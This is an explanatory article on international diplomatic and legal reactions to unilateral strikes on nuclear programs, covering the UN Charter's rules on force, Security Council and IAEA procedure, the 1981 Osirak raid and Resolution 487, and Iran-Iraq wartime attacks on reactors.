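# International diplomatic reaction to unilateral strikes on nuclear programs

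## How governments react to a strike, and the rules they invoke

A unilateral strike on a nuclear program is an attack by one or more states on another state's reactors, enrichment plants or related sites without authorisation from the UN Security Council. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In 2007 it bombed a building at al-Kibar in Syria that international inspectors later concluded was very likely a reactor. Israel and the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on Iran in February 2026.

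Third states, meaning those that were neither the attacker nor the target, could reject each of these attacks, excuse it or say nothing, and their reactions varied widely. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack on Osirak in Resolution 487, hardly any government spoke up about al-Kibar, and governments were divided over Iran. Third states now face the same choice beyond nuclear sites, because attacks in 2026 hit data centres in the Gulf. Data centres house the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence.

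Diplomats argue about strikes in a fairly fixed vocabulary, drawn mostly from the 1945 UN Charter and the treaty system for policing nuclear material.

### When the Charter allows force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against one another's territory or independence, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force under Chapter VII once it has determined that a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression exists. Article 51 preserves each state's right to defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs".

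A state that relies on Article 51 must immediately report its actions to the Security Council. Its letter commits the government to a legal theory that others can test. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Xu, 2025) reports that Israel sent a letter on 17 June 2025, four days after its first strikes on Iran, and that the United States sent its own on 27 June. The paper is inconsistent about whether the Israeli letter invoked Article 51.

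Article 51 permits self-defence if an armed attack "occurs", which on a strict reading means that a state must wait until the attack has begun. A United Nations high-level panel on threats to security took a looser view in 2004, saying that a threatened state may act first if the attack is imminent, nothing else would deflect it and the response is proportionate. This is called anticipatory self-defence, and *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, gives the example of an enemy about to launch missiles. A preventive strike, by contrast, aims at a danger that may arise later, when no attack is imminent. An example is bombing a half-built reactor because its fuel might one day go into a weapon.

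Governments often prefer a vaguer term, "pre-emptive", which the Oxford chapter reserves for strikes against an attack that looks likely and near but is not yet at the point of launch. Israel's military used the word for its June 2025 operation, as did its defence ministry in February 2026. The word has no agreed legal meaning, so listeners learn little from it about which rule the speaker relies on.

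The usual test of imminence comes from a dispute between Britain and the United States over the American steamer *Caroline*, which had been supplying rebels against the Canadian government. On 29 December 1837 Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set fire to it. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in April 1841 that Britain could justify the raid only if its need to defend itself had been "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In the same letter, reproduced in the lecture handout *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842 (2017)*, he said Britain also had to show that warning the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the boat would not have been enough. Even a justified raid had to be limited to what self-defence required.

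The Caroline raid is a weaker precedent for anticipatory self-defense than its fame suggests. By the time of the raid, the rebels had already occupied a piece of Canadian territory and shelled the mainland from it. Craig Forcese, a law professor who wrote a book on the affair, therefore sees the raid as a response to an attack that had begun weeks earlier. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, agrees and admits that he had told the story wrongly himself. Lawyers still quote the formula for self-defense that came out of the affair, which Britain accepted at the time.

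The requirement that a strike be necessary and proportionate has firmer support. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, refused to treat US attacks on Iranian oil platforms as self-defence. One reason was that it found no evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms, which made it doubtful that attacking them was necessary.

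The 2004 panel considered whether the nature of nuclear weapons can justify acting earlier, taking the case of a state that acquires the capability to make them, allegedly with hostile intent. It acknowledged the argument that the possible harm is too great to risk waiting, and that an early strike may do less damage, for instance by avoiding the fallout from destroying a reactor later. But the panel opposed acting alone, on the grounds that "allowing one to so act is to allow all." It said a government with good evidence should take it to the Security Council and that, if the Council declines to authorise force, there is still time for negotiation, deterrence and containment.

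That answer depends heavily on there being enough time. A government that fears a weapons program may think its last chance to stop it will come long before any attack is imminent, because by then the program will be buried, dispersed or finished. Reports of Israeli intelligence in June 2025 suggested a short window for action of this kind. But any state can claim such a window on the basis of secret evidence, and a rule that accepts the claim gives third states no way to check it. The panel conceded that some governments bypass the Council because they distrust its judgment, and it proposed reforming the Council instead of loosening Article 51.

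Defenders of a strike can also argue that it was part of an existing war. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) accepts that force against a non-imminent threat, nuclear or not, is probably unlawful. But it argues that Israel and Iran were already at war, through Iran's armed allies since October 2023 and through direct exchanges of fire in 2024, so the June 2025 attack was an escalation that needed no fresh justification under Article 51. The attack would still have to be necessary and proportionate. Xu replies that a large new offensive after a lull, aimed at nuclear sites that no one had been firing from, does need a fresh justification. The disagreement is about how long fighting can pause before a war counts as over, which the Charter does not specify.

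### How the Security Council and the General Assembly decide

The Security Council has fifteen members: five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. A substantive resolution needs nine votes in favour and no veto, which is a vote against by a permanent member. A permanent member that opposes a resolution but does not want to block it can abstain, as the United Nations' *Voting System* explains, and the resolution then passes if nine other members support it. In 2020 the Council adopted Resolution 2504 with four of the five permanent members abstaining, according to The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*.

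Members cannot veto procedural decisions, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* points out, so a permanent member that bombs another country cannot keep the subject off the Council's agenda if nine members want a meeting. Any UN member may bring a dispute to the Council, and the state that was attacked can take part in the debate without a vote. Permanent members can still veto substantive decisions. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on sanctions or force under Chapter VII, so an attacker with a permanent seat can block sanctions on itself.

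News reports about "a resolution" on a strike may refer to very different events:

- A draft has been circulated when its sponsors have sent the text to the other members. Nobody has voted. The sponsors may soften it or quietly let it drop.
- A draft is voted down when fewer than nine members support it. Eight votes in favour and seven abstentions are enough to defeat it, without a single vote against.
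- A draft is vetoed when at least nine members support it and a permanent member votes no. Fourteen to one can be a defeat.

A circulated draft resolution reveals only its sponsors' position, while a vote records the positions of all fifteen Security Council members, even if the draft fails. The wording is also evidence of what governments think, because members bargain over single words. Global Issues' *Journey of a Security Council resolution* (2024) reports that in the negotiations over Gaza, some members wanted a "ceasefire" and others a "cessation of hostilities". A unanimous vote may mean that everyone agreed, or that the drafters cut whatever anyone objected to.

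All UN members must carry out the UN Security Council's decisions. The Council can order economic sanctions or the breaking of diplomatic relations, and if those are inadequate, it can authorise military action. It can also condemn a strike without ordering any measures, in which case the condemnation is the only penalty it imposes on the attacker.

Every UN member has one vote in the General Assembly, and none has a veto. The Assembly may discuss any matter within the scope of the Charter, including a strike, and may recommend what states should do about it. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Abstainers do not count as voting, so a resolution can pass with the support of well under half the membership. Since 2022, a government that casts a veto in the Security Council has to expect that the Assembly may meet to debate it publicly.

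The UN General Assembly's recommendations on a strike do not bind the attacker or anyone else, and it cannot suspend or expel a member unless the Security Council first recommends it. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may not make a recommendation about a dispute while the Council is dealing with it, but in practice the two bodies have long worked on the same conflicts in parallel. An Assembly vote is best read as the widest available survey of government opinion, and it includes governments that would otherwise never have issued a statement.

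### The treaty, the inspectors and the IAEA

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and keeps the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Much of the argument about strikes arises because the plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a state can come close to a weapon while using equipment that the treaty permits.

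States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The state declares its material and facilities. Inspectors then measure the material, put seals and cameras on it, and compare what they find with the state's records. Safeguards work well for declared material, but hidden sites are harder to detect. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors wider access to look for them, but it is voluntary.

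Two bodies of member states govern the IAEA, and neither can authorise force. The Board of Governors has 35 members, meets several times a year and takes most decisions by simple majority, with no veto. It receives the inspectors' reports and can formally decide that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. It then reports this decision, called a non-compliance finding, to the Security Council. The General Conference of all member states meets once a year to approve the budget and pass resolutions. On the Board's recommendation, it can also suspend the privileges of a member that persistently breaks the agency's rules.

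So the Board considers the record of the state under attack, and either body can consider the attacker's conduct. Attackers cite the Board's non-compliance findings, which are evidence about a nuclear program but do not authorize bombing it. The 2025 essay in Just Security, though otherwise sympathetic to Israel's case, argues that the IAEA's finding against Iran on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack, does not make preventive self-defence lawful. It does treat the finding as relevant to whether an escalation within an existing war could be proportionate.

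### A scale of reactions

Governments rarely call a strike simply right or wrong. Their responses fall into seven kinds:

| Reaction | What the government does |
|---|---|
| Silence | Makes no public statement about the strike |
| Concern | Expresses worry or regret, or takes note of the strike, without judging it |
| Call for restraint | Asks the parties to hold back, usually all of them alike |
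| Condemnation | Names the strike and rejects it |
| Legal characterisation | States that the strike was lawful or unlawful |
| Material penalty | Makes the attacker pay, for instance through sanctions or a halt to arms deliveries |
| Open support | Endorses the strike |

The reactions in the table generally grow worse for the attacker from silence down to material penalty, with open support at the opposite end from penalty. Legal characterisation often accompanies a condemnation, but a government may also call a strike lawful. It has its own row because it is harder to back away from later. A government that calls one strike unlawful can be asked why it did not say the same about the next. Silence is the most ambiguous of the seven reactions, and after the strike on al-Kibar, lawyers disagreed about when it counts as acceptance.

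Two statements from 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran, show how a government's wording determines its place on a scale of public reactions. Both appear in Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, expressed open support, writing that his country "supports the United States in acting to prevent Iran from obtaining a nuclear weapon". The leaders of Britain, France and Germany said, "We did not participate in these strikes", and added that they were in contact with their partners and committed to regional stability and the protection of civilians. Their statement goes no further than concern, because it mentions the strikes and the danger to civilians but neither rejects the attack nor asks the attackers to stop. Just Security interprets it as evasion by governments that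 knew the attack was unlawful. That may well be right about their motives, but the leaders did not call the attack unlawful, and the scale has to classify governments by what they say.

Some statements are hard to classify. A government that reaffirms an attacker's right to self-defence, as France and Germany did for Israel in June 2025, calls the strike lawful only if it also says the strike was an exercise of that right. After US troops captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the Philippines cited Washington's "underlying security considerations" and urged all parties to respect international law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Allies Offer Muted Response After Trump's Venezuela Raid* (2026). Urging all parties to respect the law is a call for restraint, because it accuses no one of breaking it.

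The raid in Venezuela did not involve a nuclear program but drew much the same range of responses. Analysts at EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies, found reactions ranging from outspoken support through "strategic silence" to strong condemnation. Governments seem to respond in these ways to any controversial use of force by a powerful state, so the nuclear facts may not explain every difference in their reactions to strikes on nuclear programs.

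A government's statements about a strike can also differ from its actions. It can denounce the strike at the United Nations and keep selling the attacker weapons, or say nothing in public and close its airspace to the bombers. Condemning a strike is also riskier for some governments than for others. In 2026, Canada had tariffs to fear from Washington, and European governments depended on American protection against Russia, so either would have risked far more by condemning a strike than a state already hostile to the United States.

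## The condemnation of Israel's strike on Osirak, 1981

Osirak was a research reactor that France had openly sold to Iraq. In June 1981 it was almost finished at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, about 26 kilometres southeast of Baghdad. On 7 June, minutes before sunset, eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 tons of high explosive on it, according to *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, by the nonproliferation scholars Spector and Cohen. The bombs killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Iran's air force had raided the site in September 1980 without stopping the work.

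Israel announced the raid the next day, and on 9 June the prime minister, Menachem Begin, took full responsibility for it at a press conference in Tel Aviv. He called it "anticipatory self-defense at its best". But he also said that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, would have produced three, four or five bombs within two to four years. An attack that far off is not imminent, so the raid was a preventive strike rather than anticipatory self-defense.

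Israel argued that the chance to strike would disappear long before any bomb existed. Its government expected the reactor to start up between July and September 1981, and bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The physics behind this "last chance" argument was sound, but it was much less certain that Osirak could have led to a bomb at all. Spector and Cohen judge that its size and design suited research. To make plutonium in secret, Iraq would have had to place uranium targets around the core and remove them between inspections.

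In an interview with CBS News a few days later, Begin said, "This attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel." He expected each of his successors to act the same way in similar circumstances. The policy that Israel will use force to stop any enemy in its region from developing weapons of mass destruction became known as the Begin doctrine. Governments were therefore reacting to an announced policy as well as to a single raid, and any government that let the raid pass could expect to hear it cited later.

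### Iraq's complaint and the inspectors' reply

The United Nations' *Summary Statement by the Secretary-General* (1981) records that Iraq asked on 8 June for an immediate meeting of the Security Council. Israel wrote to the Council's president the same day. By the time the Council met on 12 June, the UN had also received letters from Spain, Japan, Egypt, Panama, East Germany, Pakistan, the Philippines, Tunisia, India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. Egypt had a particular grievance because it had signed a peace treaty with Israel in 1979, and its president, Anwar Sadat, had met Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, three days before the raid.

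The IAEA responded faster than the Security Council. Its director-general, Sigvard Eklund, told the Board of Governors on 9 June that Israel had in effect attacked the safeguards system too. Iraq had joined the NPT, declared its reactor and admitted inspectors. Israel, which was not a party to the treaty, had then bombed the reactor on the grounds that inspections would fail. If other governments accepted that reasoning, joining the treaty would no longer protect a country from such attacks.

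On 12 June the IAEA Board of Governors condemned the attack and recommended that the General Conference consider suspending Israel's rights as a member. The UN Security Council voted a week later and took note of the Board's resolution in its own. Spector and Cohen reverse this order when they describe the Board as repeating the Council's demand that Israel open its nuclear facilities to inspection.

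### What the speakers objected to

The Council debated the raid over nine meetings between 12 and 19 June. It invited at least 28 non-members to take part, not counting Israel and Iraq. Spector and Cohen count some 40 speeches, "all fiercely critical of Israel's action", presumably excluding Israel's own. These speakers all condemned the strike, but for different reasons, and some wanted the Council to do far more than others did.

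Iraq's foreign minister, Saadoun Hammadi, spoke first. According to the official record of the UN Security Council (1981), he called the raid a "flagrant act of aggression" and turned almost at once to Israel's own nuclear program. He traced it back to 1949 and described the secret reactor at Dimona, which Israel had obtained from France and passed off to the Americans as a textile factory. By his figures, Dimona could produce 5 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb somewhat stronger than the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also cited a CIA paper, released by mistake, in which the agency had concluded that Israel already had nuclear weapons.

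Much of Hammadi's case came from newspapers and books, and some of it was conjecture, such as the claim that Israel had tested a weapon with South Africa. He also blamed Israel for two raids on Osirak in September 1980. But his central point was hard to answer, because a state with an uninspected reactor, and very probably with bombs, had destroyed an inspected one. He was also preparing to demand that the Council turn its attention to Dimona.

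Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, replied that Israel had exercised its right of self-defence under Article 51. He added that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and, unlike Israel's neighbours, had never signed an armistice after the war of 1948. This was an early version of the argument that a strike within an existing war needs no new justification. It persuaded no one on the Council. Iraq was hostile to Israel, but its forces had not fought Israel since 1973, and by 1981 they were tied down in the war with Iran.

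Britain's ambassador, Anthony Parsons, gave the most precise legal answer. He argued that Israel was not responding to an armed attack by Iraq and had faced no instant or overwhelming necessity. He was applying Webster's formula from the *Caroline* affair, so he left open the possibility that a state might sometimes strike first. Sierra Leone reasoned in a similar way. Mexico, which held the Council's presidency that month, took the stricter view that a state cannot claim self-defence before an armed attack has taken place.

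France, which had supplied the reactor, objected to the strike. The strike had killed a French citizen, and Israel was in effect accusing France of selling Iraq the means to make a bomb. French officials insisted that the reactor was built for research and that their own controls and the IAEA's would have exposed any misuse. They had a commercial and political interest in saying so, but the inspectors' findings up to that point supported them. The condemnation was awkward for François Mitterrand, who had become president weeks earlier and had a reputation as a friend of Israel.

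The Soviet Union and its allies directed much of their criticism at the United States. They argued that Israel had flown American aircraft and relied on American protection, and they wanted penalties. The debate gave Moscow a chance to show Arab governments how American friendship with Israel harmed them.

Japan had been among the first to write to the Council, but it wanted to keep the debate narrow. When Tunisia proposed inviting the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) to speak with the same rights as a member state, Japan's representative said that the direct parties to this complaint were "rather limited". The Council approved the invitation by eleven votes to one, with the United States against and Britain, France and Japan abstaining. A week later all four voted to condemn the raid. They were willing to censure Israel over Osirak without joining the wider Arab case against it, and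 a resolution that combined the two would probably have lost some of their votes.

### The bargain between Kirkpatrick and Hammadi

Iraq wanted sanctions, and the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Seeking Consensus Statement on Israeli Raid* described a harsh Iraqi-backed text that called for military and economic measures against Israel. The United States would certainly have vetoed that text, and France reportedly began looking for a milder one. Jeane Kirkpatrick, the American ambassador, told reporters that her speech was "a lot less important than finding a consensus resolution."

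Kirkpatrick and Hammadi then negotiated privately for two days in the offices of the UN secretary-general, Kurt Waldheim. The meeting was unusual because Iraq had broken off diplomatic relations with the United States in 1967. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Insists Vote in Council Condemned Raid Not Israel Which Remains Friend*, the two sought wording that Iraq could accept and that would not force an American veto. Hammadi had earlier read out a text approved by members of the Islamic Conference, an organisation of Muslim states. The Christian Science Monitor's *US, Iraq agree on A-raid resolve* reported that the compromise reached on 18 June appeared to resemble that text.

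Hammadi dropped his demand for sanctions. In return, the United States accepted a strong condemnation, a finding that Israel had clearly violated the Charter, a call for inspections in Israel and a statement that Iraq deserved redress. Iraq lost little, because a veto would have left it with neither sanctions nor a condemnation. It gained the vote of Israel's closest ally, which no draft with sanctions could have won. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Security Council Expected to Vote Unanimously on Resolution Condemning Israel* reported the main points of the agreed draft on the eve of the vote, and the Council adopted the central clauses almost unchanged.

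Washington had several reasons to accept the compromise. The Reagan administration was courting Arab governments and planned to sell AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia over Israel's opposition. A veto would have made the United States look like a partner in the raid, as the Soviet Union was already claiming it was, and would have damaged a treaty system that Washington had done more than almost anyone to build. Because the compromise contained no penalty, a vote in favour did Israel no material harm.

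Some in the administration disliked the result. Aides to the secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters on his plane that Kirkpatrick had handled the talks badly and that Haig had needed to intervene from Peking and Manila. The State Department denied this, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Dept. Denies Reports Haig Differed with UN Envoy*. A spokesman called her "unusually skillful" and said that she had kept Haig and Reagan fully informed. The anonymous aides and the spokesman all had reasons to slant their accounts, but if the denial is roughly right, Kirkpatrick was carrying out the president's policy when she voted rather than improvising.

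Kirkpatrick then played down the vote, telling the Council that the United States found a violation of the Charter solely because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means of settling the dispute. She said the resolution condemned the act and not Israel, which remained "a friend and ally".

Kirkpatrick's reasoning differed from Britain's on the point that matters most for later cases. If Parsons was right, the strike was unlawful however much diplomacy Israel had tried first, because no attack on Israel was imminent. On Kirkpatrick's account, the strike might have been lawful if Israel had tried more diplomacy. Both governments voted for a resolution that called the strike a "clear violation", but Kirkpatrick's reasoning left the United States free to judge a later strike differently.

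### What the Council decided, and what it left out

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted for resolution 487 on 19 June 1981: the five permanent members and East Germany, Ireland, Japan, Mexico, Niger, Panama, the Philippines, Spain, Tunisia and Uganda. The Council's page *Security Council resolution 487 (1981)* lists no abstentions.

The preamble laid out the grounds. Members noted that Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities, and that the IAEA had testified that these were "satisfactorily applied to date". They noted that Israel had never joined the treaty. They called the attack premeditated and quoted Article 2(4), the Charter's ban on force. Seven operative clauses follow in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 487 (1981)* (1981):

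| Clause | What the Council did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and of the norms of international conduct | The Council never withdrew or qualified it |
| 2 | Called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof" | Israel kept the Begin doctrine and bombed a Syrian site in 2007 |
| 3 | Judged the attack a serious threat to the entire safeguards regime | The dispute moved to the IAEA's General Conference |
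| 4 | Recognised the right of Iraq and all other states to peaceful nuclear programs | France never rebuilt the reactor |
| 5 | Called on Israel "urgently" to place its nuclear facilities under safeguards | Dimona remains outside them |
| 6 | Considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" | Israel paid nothing |
| 7 | Asked the secretary-general to report regularly on implementation | The reports could not compel Israel to do anything |

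The first clause condemns the strike and makes a legal judgment about it, and the word "clear" rules out the argument that the law was unsettled. The second clause's reference to threats seems to be a response to Begin, who had just promised more such raids.

In the fourth clause, the Council recognized Iraq's right to develop a peaceful nuclear program consistent with the "internationally accepted objectives of preventing nuclear-weapons proliferation". This wording affirmed the right without vouching for Iraq's intentions. In the fifth, the Council called on Israel to place its own nuclear facilities under international safeguards, which was part of what Hammadi, Iraq's foreign minister, had sought. In the sixth, it considered Iraq entitled to "appropriate redress" but set no sum or deadline and named no body to decide what would be appropriate.

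Sanctions are the largest omission, and the drafters also avoided the Chapter VII terms that might have led to them, such as "threat to the peace" and "act of aggression". Hammadi had called the raid aggression, but the resolution uses the term "military attack". Members expressed concern about a "danger to international peace and security", which is close to the Charter's wording but not the same. No clause begins with "decides", the verb the Council normally uses when it means to bind. The Council instead used "calls" and "considers" for inspections and redress, the two points on which Israel would have had to act.

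The resolution also does not mention Article 51. The Council plainly rejected Israel's claim of self-defence when it called the attack a clear violation of the Charter, since lawful self-defence would not violate it. But the Council did not explain why the claim failed, so the resolution leaves unclear when a state may strike first. Mexico could conclude that states may never do so, Britain that they may do so only when an attack is imminent, and the United States that Israel should have tried harder to negotiate. The Council would probably have lost its unanimity if it had tried to settle the question.

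### What the raid cost Israel

The United States, Israel's main arms supplier, imposed the quickest penalty. Within two days of learning of the raid, the White House suspended F-16 deliveries to Israel, beginning with four aircraft that were about to leave. American law allows buyers to use such weapons only for purposes like legitimate self-defence, and Haig told Congress that Israel might have broken its agreement with the United States.

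The United States suspended aircraft deliveries to Israel for about two months, only partly because of Osirak. In July Israel bombed Beirut and killed many civilians, which led Washington to prolong the suspension. When Secretary of State Haig announced in August that deliveries would resume, the administration declined to rule, then or later, on whether Israel had broken its arms agreement with the United States. The United States had voted for the UN finding that Israel violated the Charter, but a ruling on the arms agreement could have obliged it to act. Reagan had already said publicly that Israel had reason to fear Iraq, and Congress was divided. In November the two governments signed an agreement on strategic cooperation.

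The UN General Assembly debated the raid in November 1981. One delegate reminded the Assembly that IAEA inspectors had examined Iraq's installation as recently as January and found it in order. On 13 November, the Assembly condemned Israel for an act of aggression by 109 votes to 2, with 34 abstentions and only Israel and the United States opposed. Spector and Cohen date the vote to 10 November, but delegates were still debating the item on 12 November.

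The United States voted for the June resolution but against the November one because the text had changed. The Assembly used the word aggression, called on states to stop arming Israel and asked the Security Council for enforcement action, all of which Kirkpatrick had kept out of the June resolution. The 34 governments that abstained had not necessarily come to excuse the raid, since a government could stand by the June condemnation and still refuse to support an arms cut-off. The Security Council did not take up the Assembly's requests.

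Iraq's best hope of a lasting penalty was the IAEA, where the United States had no veto. Iraq tried to have Israel expelled at the General Conference in September 1981. According to an American government account from that December, published by the National Security Archive (1981), several Latin American delegates did not want to exclude Israel but were under heavy pressure from Iraq. The American mission estimated that even with the Western group solidly opposed, Iraq could be stopped only if most of the Latin Americans joined the opposition. Iraq then overreached by flatly rejecting a compromise from Britain and other members of the European Community. It ran into difficulties of its own and eventually had to retreat.

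The conference settled for suspending technical assistance to Israel and postponed the question of its membership rights for a year. Israel had an advanced nuclear establishment of its own, so losing the agency's technical help was a minor inconvenience.

The threat to Israel's membership was more serious, and the General Conference partly carried it out in September 1982, when a narrow majority refused to accept the Israeli delegation's credentials and shut Israel out of the rest of the meeting. The American delegation walked out, and the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor at about a quarter of its budget, suspended its participation in the agency. It returned early in 1983, after the agency had confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Other governments could see that further action against Israel might lead the United States to withdraw again.

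By 1985 the General Conference was ready to accept an Israeli assurance that states should not attack nuclear facilities devoted to peaceful purposes. This was a smaller concession than it appeared, because Begin had never claimed a right to bomb peaceful reactors. He had defended the strike by claiming that Osirak was not peaceful, and the assurance still left Israel free to make that judgment about other reactors.

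### What governments learned later about Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, near buildings that other inspectors had visited regularly and found in order. Israel's supporters took this as vindication, because Saddam had wanted a bomb, as Begin had said, and the safeguards that the Council praised in 1981 had proved easy to evade.

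Most of the program the inspectors uncovered, however, dated from after the raid, and its main route to a bomb was enriched uranium, not plutonium from a reactor like Osirak. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who has studied the program through Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq's effort before 1981 was slow and poorly directed, and that the attack persuaded Saddam to secretly commit far more people and money to it. The raid may therefore have strengthened Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, though no one can know how fast Iraq would have moved with Osirak intact.

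American officials later came to view the raid more favorably. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force in 1981 a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor, with a note thanking him for making the American campaign against Iraq easier. But this was a personal gesture, and Washington did not repudiate its vote. In 2002 the administration of George W. Bush claimed a broad right to act against threats before they had fully formed, but his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that the doctrine did not give any country permission to strike "without exhausting other means, including diplomacy", as Spector and Cohen quote her. Kirkpatrick had faulted Israel in 1981 for failing to exhaust those means.

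The discoveries of 1991 affect some reasons for condemning the strike more than others. Mexico and Britain held that Israel acted unlawfully because no armed attack had occurred or was imminent, and evidence about Iraq's ambitions does not change that argument. The discoveries matter much more to the American argument about peaceful alternatives, because inspections that miss a weapons program make those alternatives look weaker than they did at the time. The Security Council has never reconsidered its condemnation.

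## Strikes on reactors during wars, 1980–1998

Iran bombed the Osirak reactor on 30 September 1980, in the second week of its war with Iraq and eight months before Israel bombed it, but did little lasting damage. Four F-4E Phantoms, each carrying 3,000 pounds of bombs, flew in low over central Iraq at dawn after refuelling from a tanker, according to The National Interest's *How Israel and Iran Teamed up to Crush Iraq's Nuclear Bomb Program* (2019).

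The Security Council took no decision on the raid. Two days earlier, in resolution 479, it had called on both countries to stop using force, and it did not adopt another resolution on the war until July 1982. Neither resolution mentions a reactor. When the Council debated Osirak in June 1981, Iraq's foreign minister brought up the attacks of September 1980 but blamed Israel for them. The United States did not take the raid to the Council, although it had a strong motive to embarrass Tehran, which was holding its diplomats hostage.

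Iran had a better legal case than Israel would later have. Iraq had invaded on 22 September, so an armed attack had plainly occurred and Iran did not have to argue that one was imminent. The remaining question was whether a research reactor was a lawful target, which depended on the law governing how states fight wars, not the Charter's rules on when they may use force. The nearest rule was Article 56 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids attacks on nuclear power stations, even those that are military objectives, if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. It does not mention research reactors, and neither Iran nor Iraq had ratified the protocol. A government could therefore ignore the Iranian raid and condemn the Israeli one without contradicting itself, though there is little sign that any government thought the matter through at the time.

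### Iran's complaints about Bushehr

Iraq's attacks on the Bushehr power plant are a harder case because Iran complained about them repeatedly and in detail. The plant was to have two reactors on Iran's Gulf coast. Its contractor had stopped work in February 1979, when the plant was about 85 per cent complete by Iran's estimate.

Iran reported that a missile struck the edge of the site at 3:33 a.m. on 24 March 1984 and damaged a workshop. Reza Amrollahi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, wrote to the IAEA on 9 April to ask for an emergency meeting of the Board of Governors. Hans Blix, who had succeeded Eklund as director-general, consulted the Board's officers and refused on 11 May. He noted that seven weeks had passed since the attack, that the Board would meet in June anyway, and that the unfinished plant contained no fissionable material that could escape. The exchange appears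 in the IAEA's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran and the Director General* (1984).

Iraq denied the attack. Its ambassador called the story "totally unfounded and a clear fabrication" and pointed out that neither side had reported any action in the area that day in its military communiqués. Iran had given Blix photographs and missile fragments. Amrollahi invited the agency to inspect the site and asked the Board to put the attack on its June agenda.

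The Board dealt with that request in a few minutes on 5 June. Iraq's governor proposed leaving the item off the agenda and Egypt's governor supported him, according to the summary record in the IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of Iraq* (1984). The chairman allowed Amrollahi to speak only on procedure. Amrollahi said Iran was entitled to the treatment Iraq had received "in similar circumstances", and reminded the Board that Iran had condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor even while at war with Iraq. The Iraqi governor interrupted on a point of order. When Amrollahi finished, nobody else asked to speak, and the Board adopted its agenda without a vote, leaving the item off.

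Amrollahi did not mention Iran's own 1980 raid on that reactor, either at the meeting or in his letters. He later complained that the Americans, the Iraqis and the chairman had arranged the outcome beforehand. They may have, but no American is recorded as speaking on the item. Egypt's position is more revealing, because it had protested to the Security Council about Osirak three years earlier but by 1984 was backing Iraq in the war with Iran, as were most Arab governments.

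Iran reported two more attacks in early 1985, one of which killed a member of the plant's staff. *Letter Dated 26 April 1985 from the Permanent Representative* (Rajaie-Khorassani, 1985), sent to the Security Council, included a long protest by Amrollahi, who wanted Blix to take steps to expel Iraq from the IAEA. Amrollahi asked why the agency bothered to collect Iraq's denials if Iraq was free to destroy the plant because it was 85 per cent finished instead of 100.

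In a reply that the UN circulated as *Note by the Secretary-General* (1985), Blix said that checking war damage was not his job when a plant was still under construction, held no radioactive material and was not yet under safeguards. He had reported this view to the Board, and no member had objected. The agency's Statute did not provide for expulsion.

Safeguards are a better explanation than the state of construction for why the agency treated the two cases so differently. The agency had been inspecting Osirak but had no inspection arrangements at Bushehr. Osirak was also unfinished when Israel hit it, so the state of construction alone cannot explain the difference. Amrollahi accused the agency of neglecting the arrangements for Bushehr, which he said should have been in force by December 1978, more than two months before the contractor stopped work. Blix denied any negligence.

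Blix's position softened once Iran had moved some nuclear material to the site. After Iraq struck again in November 1987, he sent condolences for the dead and offered a mission to assess the damage, provided that Iran first described the state of the material. He added that the small amount stored there could not create a significant radiation hazard for the public. The IAEA's *Telex Messages to the Director General* (1987) records that Amrollahi held the agency "fully responsible" for the attacks. Iraq bombed the plant again in July 1988, weeks before the war ended.

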